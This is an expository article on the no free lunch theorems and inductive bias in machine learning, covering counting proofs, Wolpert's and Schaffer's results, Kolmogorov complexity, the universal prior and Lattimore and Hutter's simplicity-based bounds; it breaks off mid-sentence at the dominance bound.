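# No free lunch theorems and the need for inductive bias in learning

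## Inductive bias, universal machines and universal priors

According to the no free lunch theorems, all methods of learning or search perform equally well on average over all problems of a given kind, if each problem counts equally. A method that beats chance on some problems must do worse than chance on others. So a learner that generalises well from examples relies on some preference among the possible answers that the examples did not supply. Machine learning researchers call this preference an inductive bias. The term covers anything that makes a learner choose one prediction over another when the data allow both.

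The no free lunch theorems took their modern form in the 1990s, though the worry behind them goes back to the eighteenth century. The best-known attempt at an all-purpose bias dates from 1964, when Ray Solomonoff proposed weighting possible data by the length of the computer programs that generate them. These weights depend on which computer is used to measure program length.

### Why the data do not fix the next label

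In supervised learning, a learner receives a training set of examples. Each example pairs an input, such as a photograph, with a label, such as the name of the animal in it. The learner must then label inputs that were not in the training set. Its error rate on these unseen inputs is called its off-training-set error, which memorising the training set does not reduce.

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, give a small example. Inputs and labels are whole numbers from 0 to 18, and the arithmetic wraps round, so that 18 plus 1 is 0. The training set has three examples: the label of 4 is 4, the label of 8 is 8, and the label of 11 is 11. What is the label of 0? Most people would answer 0, from the rule $f_1(x) = x$. But the rule

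$$f_2(x) = x + (x-4)(x-8)(x-11)$$

fits the examples just as well, because the added product vanishes at 4, 8 and 11. At 0 it gives 9. In all, $19^{16}$ functions (about 288 quintillion) fit the training set, and each of the 19 possible labels for 0 has an equal share of them behind it.

In this arithmetic, $f_1$ belongs to the family of straight lines $a_1x + a_0$, and $f_2$ belongs to the family $x^3 - 4x^2 + a_1x + a_0$. Each family has only 361 functions, against 130,321 polynomials of degree three or less. Statistical learning theory recommends small families, since a good fit from a short list of candidates is less likely to be a fluke, but size alone gives no reason to prefer $f_1$ here. The second family seems contrived because nobody would think of it without first seeing the data, but someone could have fixed it in advance. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that the two families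 stand on the same footing once we set aside our intuitive liking for straight lines. A learner that searches the lines does well if the truth is $f_1$ and badly if it is $f_2$, and the reverse holds for a learner that searches the other family.

David Hume raised the general problem in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739) and asked what justifies assuming that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. Henderson's *The Problem of Induction* presents Hume's answer as a dilemma. Pure reasoning cannot establish the resemblance, because the course of nature could change without contradiction, and experience cannot establish it either, because every argument from experience already assumes it.

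Mitchell (1980), in *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations*, made a similar argument about computer programs that learn a concept from examples and counterexamples. Suppose such a program treats every possible set of inputs as a candidate concept and keeps all the candidates that fit the examples, with no preference among them. For each remaining candidate that includes an unseen input, there is another that is identical except that it excludes that input. The remaining candidates therefore split evenly, and the program has no basis for classifying the input. Mitchell concluded that a learner guided only by consistency with its examples can never classify anything beyond them. He used "bias" as a neutral term for any other basis on which a learner chooses between generalisations.

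In *Limitations*, a section of their artificial intelligence textbook, Poole and Mackworth make the same point by counting bits. If each input consists of $m$ yes-or-no features, there are $2^m$ possible inputs, and labelling each of them yes or no takes $2^m$ bits. A training set of $n$ different inputs fixes $n$ of these bits and leaves the rest free. With ten features and a hundred different training inputs, 924 of the 1,024 bits are still free.

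### Hard and soft biases

A hard bias excludes some functions altogether. For example, a learner that considers only straight lines can settle on $f_1$ from any two of the three training examples above, but it fails completely when the true function is not a straight line. Utgoff and Mitchell (1982), in *Acquisition of Appropriate Bias for Inductive Concept Learning*, described this as a basic difficulty of the learning programs of their day, because a program with a fixed language cannot learn a concept that the language cannot describe, however much data it receives. They proposed a framework in which the program extends its own language.

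A soft bias rules out no function but gives some more weight than others. Statisticians usually express it as a prior, which assigns each function a probability before any data are seen. Bayes' rule turns the prior into a posterior, the probabilities after the data, by multiplying each function's prior by the probability that function gave to the observed labels, then rescaling the results to add up to one. When labels contain no noise, the multiplier is 1 for functions that fit the data and 0 for those that do not, so the relative probabilities of the functions that remain depend only on the prior. Suppose a prior makes $f_1$ a thousand times as probable as $f_2$. Both functions fit the three examples, so the ratio is still a thousand to one after the data. A learner that starts with equal probabilities for all functions gives each label for 0 a probability of 1/19, the same as before it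 saw any data.

In these terms, a hard bias gives the excluded functions a prior of zero, which Bayes' rule can never raise. Soft biases avoid this problem. Ebtekar and colleagues observe that a learner with a rich enough stock of functions need never underfit, which means doing badly even on the training set. But it can still overfit, doing well on the training set and badly on new inputs, unless its weights happen to suit the problem. A researcher who doesn't write down a prior still needs a bias. Someone who invents hypotheses one at a time and tests each on fresh data introduces preferences through the hypotheses that come to mind first.

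### Simplicity and the language of description

The usual proposal is to base the weights on simplicity. Occam's razor, a maxim named after the medieval philosopher William of Ockham, recommends the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. But which hypothesis is simplest depends on the vocabulary, as Poole and Mackworth show with three yes-or-no features, $x$, $y$ and $z$. They recode each input with three new features. Feature $a$ is 1 when an odd number of $x$, $y$ and $z$ are 1, feature $b$ is 1 when exactly one of $x$ and $y$ is 1, and feature $c$ is 1 when exactly one of $y$ and $z$ is 1. Both codings carry the same information. The translation back has the same form, with $y$ equal to 1 when an odd number of $a$, $b$ and $c$ are 1, so it gives no reason to call the first coding more basic.

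Suppose two learners see the same four training examples, and each looks for a single feature that matches the labels, but they use different vocabularies.

| $x\,y\,z$ | $a\,b\,c$ | Label in the training set | Rule "label = $y$" | Rule "label = $a$" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 1 0 | 1 1 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 0 1 | 0 1 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 1 1 | 1 0 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 0 1 | 1 0 1 | unseen | 0 | 1 |
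| 0 1 1 | 0 1 0 | unseen | 1 | 0 |
| 1 0 0 | 1 1 0 | unseen | 0 | 1 |
| 1 1 0 | 0 0 1 | unseen | 1 | 0 |

The first learner settles on $y$ and the second on $a$. Each has followed Occam's razor, and they disagree about every unseen input.

Poole and Mackworth do not find this alarming. They argue that short descriptions tend to be good guesses because languages have evolved to be useful and people often choose a data format to make learning easy. This may well explain why simplicity works in practice, but it also means the bias is in the language, where it is harder to notice.

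An appeal to simplicity rules out very little unless the description language is fixed. In information theory, every prior has a corresponding code that describes an item of probability $p$ in about $\log_2(1/p)$ bits, so whatever the prior favours has a short description in that code. Sterkenburg (2026) says in *Solomonoff Induction* that simplicity is relative to a way of describing things, just as high probability is relative to a probability distribution.

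### Universal machines and Kolmogorov complexity

Computer science offers a way to narrow the choice of language. In 1936 Alan Turing described an idealised computer, now called a Turing machine, that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape according to fixed rules. Some Turing machines, called universal machines, can imitate all the others and so run every program, given a suitable encoding. An ordinary computer with unlimited memory would be universal. There are infinitely many universal machines, which differ in how they encode programs. The reference machine, usually written $U$, is the one on which a theorist measures program length.

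The Kolmogorov complexity of an object $x$, named after the Russian mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces $x$ on the reference machine:

$$K_U(x) = \min\{\text{length}(p) : U(p) = x\}$$

Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, compare two numbers of a thousand digits each. If all the digits are nines, a one-line loop can print the number. If the digits are random, the program has to contain them all, so it is about as long as the number itself.

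The invariance theorem states that the complexities two reference machines assign to any object differ by at most a constant that depends only on the machines. This is because one machine can run the other's programs through an interpreter, a translating program of fixed length. A 1,000-bit interpreter would add almost nothing to the length of a film's description, but it would be much longer than the description of a telephone number.

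The theorem's guarantee depends on whether the machines or the sequence are chosen first. Sterkenburg notes that the complexities per symbol on two fixed machines converge as a sequence grows, but for a fixed sequence, one can choose machines that make the gap arbitrarily large. Rathmanner and Hutter concede that for any string, however complex, some universal machine gives it a complexity of 1, because a designer can build the string into the hardware. They regard such machines as a philosophical nuisance and assume a "natural" reference machine without such built-in strings. They suggest that a machine is natural if it has a short interpreter on some machine that everyone accepts. They admit that no such agreement exists, and that using the most natural machine as the standard would be circular.

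### The universal prior

Solomonoff's prior comes from a simple procedure. Feed the reference machine a stream of random bits, one coin flip for each, and watch the output. The universal prior of a sequence $x$ is the probability that the output begins with $x$:

$$M_U(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\text{length}(p)}$$

The notation $U(p)=x*$ means that program $p$ makes the machine print output that begins with $x$. The sum includes only minimal programs, which no longer print $x$ if any bits are cut from their end. Without this restriction, the same program would be counted again with every possible string of bits added to its end. The term $2^{-\text{length}(p)}$ is the probability that coin flips produce $p$. Each extra bit halves a program's contribution, so the shortest program usually contributes the most and $M_U(x)$ is roughly $2^{-K_U(x)}$.

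The predicted probability that a 1 follows the string $x$ is $M_U(x1)/M_U(x)$. If $x$ is "01" repeated fifty times, a short program that repeats "01" forever outputs 0 next. A program that outputs 1 instead has to specify where the pattern breaks, and if that takes 15 more bits, the odds in favor of 0 are about 33,000 to 1. Supervised learning fits the same scheme, since one can write inputs and labels as a single sequence and predict the next label.

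The universal prior is a soft and very inclusive bias, because it gives some probability to every sequence that a program can produce. It does assume that programs are the right set of possible explanations, which Sterkenburg counts as an inductive assumption like any other. No computer can calculate the prior exactly, because there is no general way to tell whether a long-running program will print anything more. It is attractive in theory because its total loss exceeds that of any computable rival by at most a constant. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) also proves that methods no longer tie on average when problems follow this prior, though the advantage may be small.

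But every term in the sum depends on $U$. If the interpreter between two machines takes 1,000 bits, their probabilities for the same sequence can differ by a factor of up to $2^{1000}$ and still satisfy the invariance theorem. An engineer who wanted the label 9 for input 0 in the earlier example could build a universal machine on which $f_2$ has a shorter program than $f_1$. As Sterkenburg points out, choosing a universal machine is equivalent to choosing the weights for a mixture of hypotheses. The choice of machine is therefore a preference about what to expect that someone has to make before the data arrive.

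Rathmanner and Hutter reply that the choice of machine matters only for short sequences. They argue that if the record begins with all existing scientific knowledge, the predictions will hardly depend on the machine. Sterkenburg finds less support for this in the mathematics, since for each pair of such predictors there are sequences on which their predictions never converge.

The dispute is about an ideal predictor that nobody can run, but the same issue arises in practice. Engineers choose the architecture and training procedure of a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable weights, and some mixture of these choices and the data must explain how the network generalises. Where does a learner's bias come from, and do different biases still matter once the learners have seen enough data from the same world?

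## Counting proofs that no learner beats another on average

The simplest no free lunch theorem needs only counting to prove. Suppose there are $n$ possible inputs and $k$ possible labels. A function assigns one label to each input, so there are $k^n$ functions. A noise-free training set with $m$ different inputs fixes $m$ of the labels, so $k^{n-m}$ functions fit the data. Now choose any unseen input and any label for it. The other $n-m-1$ unseen inputs can still take any labels, so exactly $k^{n-m-1}$ of the fitting functions assign the chosen label to that input. Each possible label for an unseen input is therefore assigned by $1/k$ of the fitting functions.

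A learner's prediction at the unseen input can depend only on the training data. All $k^{n-m}$ functions produce the same training data, so the learner predicts the same label under all of them and is right for $1/k$ of them. The same is true for every other unseen input and every other set of training labels. Every learner therefore has an off-training-set error of $1 - 1/k$ averaged over all functions, which is 1/2 when there are two labels. This average doesn't depend on how the learner reaches its prediction or, as Ebtekar and colleagues note, on how well it fits the training data.

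The two learners tie on more than their average. In the earlier example, four of the eight inputs, each made of three yes-or-no features, are labelled, and the learners settled on the rules "label = $y$" and "label = $a$". Each of the other four inputs could have either label, so 16 functions fit the data.

| Errors on the four unseen inputs | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of functions, for the learner using "label = $y$" | 1 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
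| Number of functions, for the learner using "label = $a$" | 1 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 1 |

The two learners disagree about every unseen input, so on the function where one gets them all right, the other gets them all wrong. A third learner with a different rule would have the same tally.

Feedback after each prediction does not help on average either. In *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) imagine someone who predicts each morning whether the oatmeal will be tasty, knowing how it was on all earlier days. Over three days there are 8 possible histories and 128 possible prediction methods. Each method is right on all three days in one history, wrong once in three histories, wrong twice in three, and wrong on all three days in one. This is because, for any given method, the record of hits and misses determines the history, so each of the eight possible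 records belongs to exactly one history.

In the earlier example with arithmetic modulo 19, which wraps round at 19, $n$ and $k$ are both 19 and the three labelled inputs make $m = 3$. For each possible label for the input 0, $19^{15}$ functions (about 15 quintillion) fit the training data and give that label. The straight line $f_1$ predicts 0, and $f_2$, which adds a product to that line, predicts 9. Since 19 is prime, the added product is zero only at the training inputs 4, 8 and 11, so $f_1$ and $f_2$ disagree at all 16 unseen inputs. A learner that answers with $f_1$ gets 16 out of 16 if $f_1$ is the truth and 0 out of 16 if $f_2$ is. Over all the functions that fit the training data, a learner that answers with either $f_1$ or $f_2$ averages 16/19 of a correct answer across the 16 unseen inputs, and gets none right for about 42 per cent of the functions.

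### An even prior learns nothing

By the same counts, a Bayesian who starts with equal probabilities for all $19^{19}$ functions learns nothing about the label at 0 from the three examples, because each possible label keeps a probability of $19^{15}/19^{16} = 1/19$. Even with 18 of the 19 inputs labelled, each possible label for the last input would still have a probability of 1/19.

This happens because giving all functions equal probability is equivalent to rolling a fair 19-sided die independently for every input. The prior therefore makes a strong assumption, that the function's value at one input is unrelated to its values at the others, even though it looks like an admission of ignorance. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* illustrates this with the colour of the sky. Even after a thousand years of blue skies, a uniform prior over all sequences of colours makes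 green as likely as blue tomorrow.

Testing hypotheses on fresh data does not solve the problem. Ebtekar and colleagues consider a statistician who has no prior. She draws a function at random from those that fit the training set, checks it on some held-out inputs, and draws again if it fails. Suppose she holds out five inputs in the modulo-19 example. A random candidate passes with probability $1/19^5$, so she needs about 2.5 million attempts on average. The function that finally passes is still no better than chance on the other eleven inputs, because she has only found a function that agrees with eight labels instead of three. Scientists do better because they don't draw their hypotheses at random.

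### The theorems of Wolpert and Schaffer

David Wolpert developed the version that gave the theorems their name. He had circulated earlier forms since 1992, and *A Conservation Law for Generalization Performance* (Schaffer, 1994) built on them and made them widely known. The full statement is in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (Wolpert, 1996).

Wolpert allows for noise, so that the same input can have different labels on different occasions. With two labels, 0 and 1, the target is then a list of probabilities, one for each input $x$, that the label of $x$ is 1. The even average lets each of these probabilities range uniformly between 0 and 1, independently of the others. In the form given by Sterkenburg and Grünwald, the theorem is that for every learner $A$ and every distribution over inputs,

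$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{targets}}\;\mathbb{E}_{S}\left[L_{\text{off}}(A(S))\right] = \tfrac{1}{2},$$

where $S$ is a random training set that leaves some inputs unseen and $L_{\text{off}}$ is the off-training-set error. The proof is the counting argument with an integral in place of a sum. Whatever the training labels are, the probability of a 1 at an unseen input still averages 1/2, so a guess of 1 and a guess of 0 are equally likely to be wrong.

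The theorem depends on how one measures error. The average must exclude the training inputs, because otherwise a learner that memorised their labels would beat one that ignored them. The measure must also treat all mistakes alike. Suppose the labels are the numbers 0, 1 and 2 and the penalty is the square of the distance from the truth. Over the three possible labels, a guess of 1 has an average penalty of 2/3 and a guess of 0 has an average penalty of 5/3. So a learner that always guesses 1 beats one that always guesses 0, even though the average weights all labels equally. Wolpert examined the differences that do exist between learners in a companion paper, *The Existence of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (1996).

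Schaffer's law expresses the same result as a sum. A learner's score on a problem is its accuracy on unseen inputs minus the accuracy of guessing. A learner with 80 per cent accuracy on a two-label problem scores 30 points, because guessing would get 50 per cent. Over all problems the scores add up to zero, so Schaffer concludes that good performance in some situations must be offset by an equal amount of bad performance in others. The sum is zero both for a learner that always answers 1, whatever the data, and for the most sophisticated method in use.

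### Why cross-validation ties with its opposite

Cross-validation is a standard way to choose between learning methods. The researcher sets aside part of the training data, trains each method on the rest, and counts its errors on the part set aside. The researcher usually repeats this with different parts, then keeps the method with the fewest errors. Wolpert compared this with "anti-cross-validation", which keeps the method with the most errors, and proved that the two perform equally well on average.

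Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, explains the result with two scientists who have the same list of favourite methods. One picks from the list by cross-validation and the other by anti-cross-validation. Because the list is fixed, each scientist's whole procedure maps a training set to predictions. Each procedure is therefore a learner, and the theorem covers all learners.

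In the modulo-19 example, let the candidates be the rules $f_1$ and $f_2$, and suppose a fourth example gives the input 0 the label 0. Cross-validation keeps $f_1$, which got the new example right, and anti-cross-validation keeps $f_2$, which predicted 9. Fifteen inputs remain unseen, and at each of them the $19^{15}$ functions that fit all four examples split evenly over the 19 labels. Both rules therefore average 15/19 correct answers over the 15 inputs. When all functions are weighted equally, a function that agrees with $f_1$ at four inputs is no more likely to agree with it at a fifth, so the success of $f_1$ at 0 is no reason to trust it elsewhere.

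Wolpert doesn't recommend anti-cross-validation. He admits that it is hard to construct a target on which it beats cross-validation, though the theorem guarantees that there are as many such targets as ones on which it loses, if each is weighted by the size of the win. He finds it odd that researchers argue over almost every other bias, such as a preference for smooth functions, but not the one implicit in testing on held-out data. He says nobody has managed to write that assumption down as a distribution over problems.

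### The worst-case theorem

Many textbooks give a different theorem under the same name. It is theorem 5.1 in *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014), where its statement does not average over problems. The theorem applies to any learner for two-label problems and any training set size $m$ smaller than half the number of possible inputs. For each such learner and size, there is a distribution over labelled examples on which some function has zero error, but the learner's error is at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7 over the draw of the training set. The error counts all inputs, including those in the training set.

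The condition on $m$ is easy to meet. There are $2^{784}$ possible black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels, and no training set will cover half of them.

The proof uses $2m$ equally likely inputs, which can be labelled in $2^{2m}$ ways. A training set of $m$ examples contains at most $m$ different inputs, so at least half of the $2m$ remain unseen. For any unseen input, the labellings can be sorted into pairs that differ only there. Both members of a pair produce the same training set, so the learner makes the same prediction for both and is wrong for exactly one. Its average error on the unseen inputs is therefore 1/2, and since these make up at least half of all the inputs, its average error overall is at least 1/4. At least one labelling must then give the learner an expected error of 1/4 or more, and this labelling is the hard case in the theorem.

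The constants 1/7 and 1/8 come from one more step. Let $p$ be the probability that the error is at least 1/8. The error is at most 1 in those cases and below 1/8 in the rest, so

$$\tfrac{1}{4} \le p + (1-p)\cdot\tfrac{1}{8},$$

which gives $p \ge 1/7$. Hirata (2025), in *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning*, wrote the theorem out as a formal proof.

This proof also averages evenly over labellings, but only to show that a bad case exists, so it doesn't assume that nature picks labellings evenly. Its conclusion is weaker in return, because it shows neither that all learners are equal nor how common the bad cases are. The theorem does show that the learner's failure is avoidable, since another learner that always answers with the right function would make no errors on the same problem.

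### Why limited classes are still learnable

Learning theorists call a class of functions learnable if a single learner, given enough examples of any function in the class, can make its error as small as desired with probability as close to 1 as desired. The number of examples may depend on the accuracy demanded but not on which function is the true one. Course slides from the National Technical University of Athens derive a corollary of the worst-case theorem that if there are infinitely many inputs, the class of all functions is not learnable. Suppose some number of examples were enough for a learner to get its error below 1/8 with probability above 6/7, whichever function is the true one. That number is less than half of the inputs, so by the theorem there is a labelling on which the learner does not reach that error with that probability.

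The proof requires a class that can produce every labelling of the $2m$ inputs, so it doesn't apply to smaller classes that can't. Consider rules that label a number 1 if it exceeds some threshold and 0 otherwise. No such rule can label the smaller of two numbers 1 and the larger 0, so the pairs in the proof don't exist. A class's Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs on which it can produce every labelling, which is 1 for threshold rules. With two labels, a class is learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite.

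But the VC dimension only measures how flexible a class is. Ebtekar and colleagues give a short proof that it stays the same if we take any fixed function, however irregular, and flip the labels of every rule in the class wherever that function equals 1. If the function is a long record of coin flips, the threshold rules turn into what looks like noise, yet the scrambled class has the same guarantee as the original. A learner that searches the scrambled class learns scrambled thresholds from just as few examples. They also show that other standard tools for proving that a learner generalises have the same limitation. So an engineer can use learning theory to show that a small class is safe from overfitting, but has to choose which small class to use on other grounds.

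There is still an apparent contradiction to clear up. Suppose a class has 1,000 rules and the learner sees 10,000 examples. If it picks the rule with the fewest training errors, its expected error exceeds that of the best rule in the class by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln 1000}{2 \times 10000}} \approx 0.019.$$

Sterkenburg and Grünwald prove this bound for every target. They also prove a matching bound for a learner that picks the rule with the *most* training errors, which ends up as close to the worst rule in the class as the first learner does to the best. These results seem to conflict with Wolpert's theorem, which implies that the two learners tie on average.

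Wolpert's usual answer is that such bounds include error on the training inputs and his theorem does not. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that this often makes no practical difference. With 40 yes-or-no features, all combinations equally likely, and fewer than a million examples, a new input almost never repeats an old one, and the two measures of error differ by less than about one in a million. They instead resolve the contradiction by pointing out that, under the even average, the best and worst rules in a class of 1,000 can both be expected to have an error close to 1/2. The guarantee is then true but useless, and it is consistent with the tie between learners.

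This also explains a warning in Wolpert's 1996 paper, where he proved that a low training error, a small VC dimension and a large training set do not together make a low off-training-set error probable. A learning guarantee covers all the training sets that a fixed target might have produced, whereas a scientist has one training set and an unknown target. If all targets are equally likely, a small class will almost never fit a large training set well, so the guarantee is almost never tested. When a good fit does occur, it is due to chance, and the expected error on unseen inputs is still 1/2. To take a good fit as a sign of a good rule, the scientist must already think that targets close to some rule in the class are not as rare as they would be if all targets were equally likely.

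### Learning a bias from past problems

Ebtekar and colleagues prove a second theorem, which applies the same count to learning a bias from earlier problems. It answers the objection that people have learned from experience which biases work. For example, straight lines have served well in thousands of earlier problems, so it seems reasonable to try them on the next one.

Suppose there are $N$ problems, each with its own function from $n$ inputs to $k$ labels, and suppose, in the learner's favor, that it sees the whole function after each problem. The sequence of problems is then itself a function, which assigns each position from 1 to $N$ one of $k^n$ labels, each standing for a possible function. After $m$ problems, $k^{(N-m)n}$ sequences are still possible, and exactly $k^{(N-m-1)n}$ of them continue with any given function. In the modulo-19 setting there are about $2 \times 10^{24}$ functions.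 Even if $f_1$ has been the correct function in a thousand consecutive problems, each of these functions comes next in equally many of the remaining sequences.

They make the same point about evolution with a toy model. It has an infinite population of creatures, each born with a fixed function from inputs to responses. Every day brings one input, and only the creatures that respond with the same number survive. The inputs on the first four days are 4, 8, 11 and 0. If the original population had equal numbers of every function, 1/19 of the remaining creatures survive each day, including the fourth, so three rounds of selection have not made the survivors any better at a new task. Selection here works exactly like Bayes' rule, with the original population as the prior, so the survivors can improve only if some functions were more common than others at the start.

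Wolpert gives a version of the argument in which two professors design search algorithms. Professor Smith's algorithms have beaten Professor Jones's most of the time. One rule predicts that Smith will keep winning, and another predicts that Jones will start winning. The second rule does better than the first in as many possible universes as it does worse, even if Jones only ever produces random search.

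Experience can still help form a bias. An even count over sequences treats the problems as unrelated, just as an even count over functions treats the inputs as unrelated. Someone who gives more weight to sequences in which neighbouring problems resemble each other can learn a great deal from the first thousand problems. But that weighting is also a bias, and it was there before the first problem. The theorem rules out only the claim that all of a learner's bias came from experience.

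### Is the even average realistic?

Critics soon objected to the averaging. Rao, Gordon and Spears (1995), in *For Every Generalization Action, Is There Really an Equal and Opposite Reaction?*, accept Schaffer's law but argue that it matters only in a uniformly random universe, because it sums performance over all targets regardless of how probable each one is. They reduce the law to the trivial observation that if both labels of an unseen input count equally, any guess is right in half the cases. They propose weighting each target by its probability. Gains and losses then balance only if the probabilities have certain symmetries.

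The even average over functions is strange because it is in effect an average over random noise. With two labels and 1,000 inputs, there are $2^{1000}$ functions but fewer than $2^{980}$ programs shorter than 980 bits. So fewer than one function in a million can be compressed by 21 bits or more, and nearly all the rest look like coin flips, which all methods predict equally badly.

Wolpert agrees with much of this. He wrote in 1996 that he was not claiming that all learners perform equally in the real world, and in 2020 that the theorems in no way advocate a uniform distribution over problems. He describes the even average as a tool for comparing learners without assuming any distribution, and he puts the role of the distribution in a formula. For a learner $A$ with training data $d$, in simplified form,

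$$\text{expected error} = \sum_f P(f \mid d)\cdot \text{err}(A(d), f).$$

The first factor is the probability of each target given the data, which doesn't depend on the learner. The second is the learner's off-training-set error on that target, regardless of how probable the target is. The learner does well if its errors are small on the probable targets, which Wolpert describes in terms of how well it is "aligned" with the world.

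So the critics need to show more than that the world is not uniform. An uneven distribution can leave all learners tied, as when the labels in the training set follow a neat pattern while all the others are fair coin flips. An uneven distribution that breaks the tie may favour the wrong learner. If the world favoured targets like $f_2$, trying straight lines first would do worse than guessing. Wolpert therefore thinks that anyone who defends a method by citing the regularity of the world has to say which regularity, and why the method suits it.

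Wolpert also defends the even average itself. All learners again perform equally well if one averages over all possible distributions of problems rather than over problems, so he calls the uniform distribution the average case rather than an unusual one. Sterkenburg and Grünwald find this unconvincing, since an even average over distributions needs as much justification as an even average over functions. They also note that his claim grew stronger over time. In 1992 he wrote that pure reasoning cannot rule out a universe in which nothing can be learned. By 1996 he was claiming that there are no distinctions between learners before one makes assumptions. They argue that this stronger claim rests on a uniform distribution that he never justified, and they question why the burden of proof should fall on the person who rejects it.

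Their argument is stronger on this point. The counts are equal, but concluding that all learners are equally good requires assuming that every function is equally probable, and no theorem establishes that assumption. The need for a bias does not depend on it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald state the remaining result without using an average. They say that for every learner that works from data alone, there is a problem on which it does badly and another such learner does well. They also argue that a method can still be justified relative to the assumptions its user gives it.

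The dispute over the even average leaves open which uneven average to use. Wolpert regards the universal prior as one more assumption. He says proofs that some learners beat others under it are correct and consistent with his theorems, because they start from a prior that favours short programs.

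## Proofs that replace the even average with a universal prior

Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter wrote *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* to find out what happens to the tie between learners when simple problems count for more. They start from the even average. The loss $L_A(f)$ of a learner $A$ is its off-training-set error when the true function is $f$. Its expected loss under a distribution $P$ over functions is

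$$L_A(P) = \sum_f P(f)\,L_A(f).$$

If $P$ makes all functions equally probable, the counting argument shows that every learner has an expected loss of $1-1/k$, where $k$ is the number of labels. Lattimore and Hutter change only $P$.

Lattimore and Hutter put the inputs in a fixed order and write each function as the string of its labels, so that the universal prior's probability for the string can serve as the function's probability. Some programs print a few bits and then run forever without printing more, so the probabilities that the next bit is 0 or 1 can add up to less than one. Lattimore and Hutter therefore rescale the two probabilities at every step to add up to one.

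### How the universal prior breaks the tie

Suppose the labels are 0 and 1, the inputs are all $2^n$ strings of $n$ bits, and the learner sees the labels of all but $k$ of them, where $k$ now stands for the number of unseen inputs. Lattimore and Hutter prove that for any fixed $k$, once $n$ is large enough, some learner has an expected loss below 1/2.

The learner in the proof answers 1 for every unseen input if all the training labels are 1. Otherwise it always gives the same answer, 0 or 1, whichever has the lower expected loss over the functions with at least one 0 among the training labels. On any function, the losses of "always 0" and "always 1" add up to 1, so the better of the two does no worse than chance on average.

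The gain comes from the case where all the training labels are 1. The function that is 1 everywhere has a short program, so its probability stays above some fixed number $\delta$ however many inputs there are. Another $2^k - 1$ functions have the same training labels, but each of them breaks the pattern somewhere among the unseen inputs, and a program for it has to specify where. As $n$ grows, the combined probability of these functions, $\varepsilon_n$, shrinks towards zero. The learner's expected loss is at most

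$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1-\delta) + \varepsilon_n,$$

which falls below 1/2 once $\varepsilon_n$ is less than $\delta/2$. This step relies on the unseen inputs coming late in the order. If the only unseen input came first, the function with a 0 there and 1s everywhere else would also have a short program, and its probability would not shrink.

Lattimore and Hutter rightly call their own proposition "extremely weak". With $n = 20$ and $k = 10$, the learner sees 1,048,566 labels and has to guess the remaining ten, and the proof establishes an advantage on only one function. The proposition still shows that the tie came from the even average. They leave optimisation aside as more complicated, because there the learner's choices affect what it observes.

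### Choosing the simplest labelling that fits

A stronger result uses a learner called $A^*$, which picks the simplest labelling that agrees with the training set and predicts from it. The complexity of a function, written $K(f)$, is roughly the length of the shortest program that prints the function's labels when given the list of inputs. A function that copies the last bit of each input is therefore simple even if the list of inputs is complex.

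How well $A^*$ does depends on which inputs the training set contains. Suppose the inputs are the 16 four-bit strings and each label is the string's first bit. If the training set consists of the eight strings that start with 0, the simplest labelling that fits it is probably 0 everywhere, and $A^*$ gets the other eight wrong. If coin flips decide which strings to include, the training set will very likely contain strings of both kinds, and $A^*$ will probably find the right rule.

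Lattimore and Hutter turn this into a bound on the loss. Suppose a biased coin selects a fraction $\theta$ of $N$ inputs for the training set. No program can describe the resulting list of selections in many fewer bits than such coin flips normally take. Now suppose $A^*$ makes many errors. They all fall on inputs that the coin left out, because $A^*$ agrees with the true function on the training set. Someone with a program for the true function and a program for the labelling that $A^*$ chose could compare the two and mark every disagreement as an input the coin left out, which would shorten the description of the coin flips. The saving cannot be much larger than the combined length of the two programs, or the flips would be compressible after all. And the labelling that $A^*$ chose is no more complex than the true function. For small $\theta$, large $N$ and a simple list of inputs, this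 gives approximately

$$L_{A^*}(f) \lesssim \frac{2K(f)}{\theta N}.$$

With a million inputs, a tenth of them labelled, and a function with $K(f)$ of 500 bits, the bound on the loss is 0.01. The full version includes constants that Lattimore and Hutter put at around 100 to 500 bits each, which could raise the bound to about 0.015. For a function with no pattern, $K(f)$ is about a million bits and the bound is 20, which guarantees nothing because the loss can never exceed 1. Most functions have no pattern, so the result is compatible with the no free lunch theorem. The bound also holds for each function separately and doesn't assume that problems are drawn from the universal prior.

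No computer can run $A^*$, but one could approximate it by running all programs for longer and longer and keeping the simplest labelling found so far. The answers would eventually stop changing, but nobody could tell when they had. Lattimore and Hutter suggest ordinary compression software as a practical substitute for $K$.

### The dominance bound

A learner that sees the right answer after every prediction has a stronger guarantee. Suppose the learner gives a probability to each possible next bit, and its loss is $\log_2(1/p)$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the bit that occurs. Its loss is 1 bit for a probability of 1/2, about 0.15 bits for 0.9 and about 3.3 bits for 0.1. The probabilities it gives to the successive bits of a sequence $x$ multiply to give the probability $\mu(x)$ of the whole sequence, so its total loss is $-\log_2 \mu(x)$.

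Take a list of predictors $\mu_1, \mu_2, \ldots$ and give each a positive weight $w(i)$, with the weights adding up to at most one. The mixture

$$\xi(x) = \sum_i w(i)\,\mu_i(x)$$

is also a predictor. No term in the sum is negative, so the sum is at least as large as any one of its terms, and $\xi(x) \ge w(i)\mu_i(x)$ for every $i$ and every $x$. This property is called dominance. The mixture's regret, meaning its extra loss compared with predictor $i$, is then

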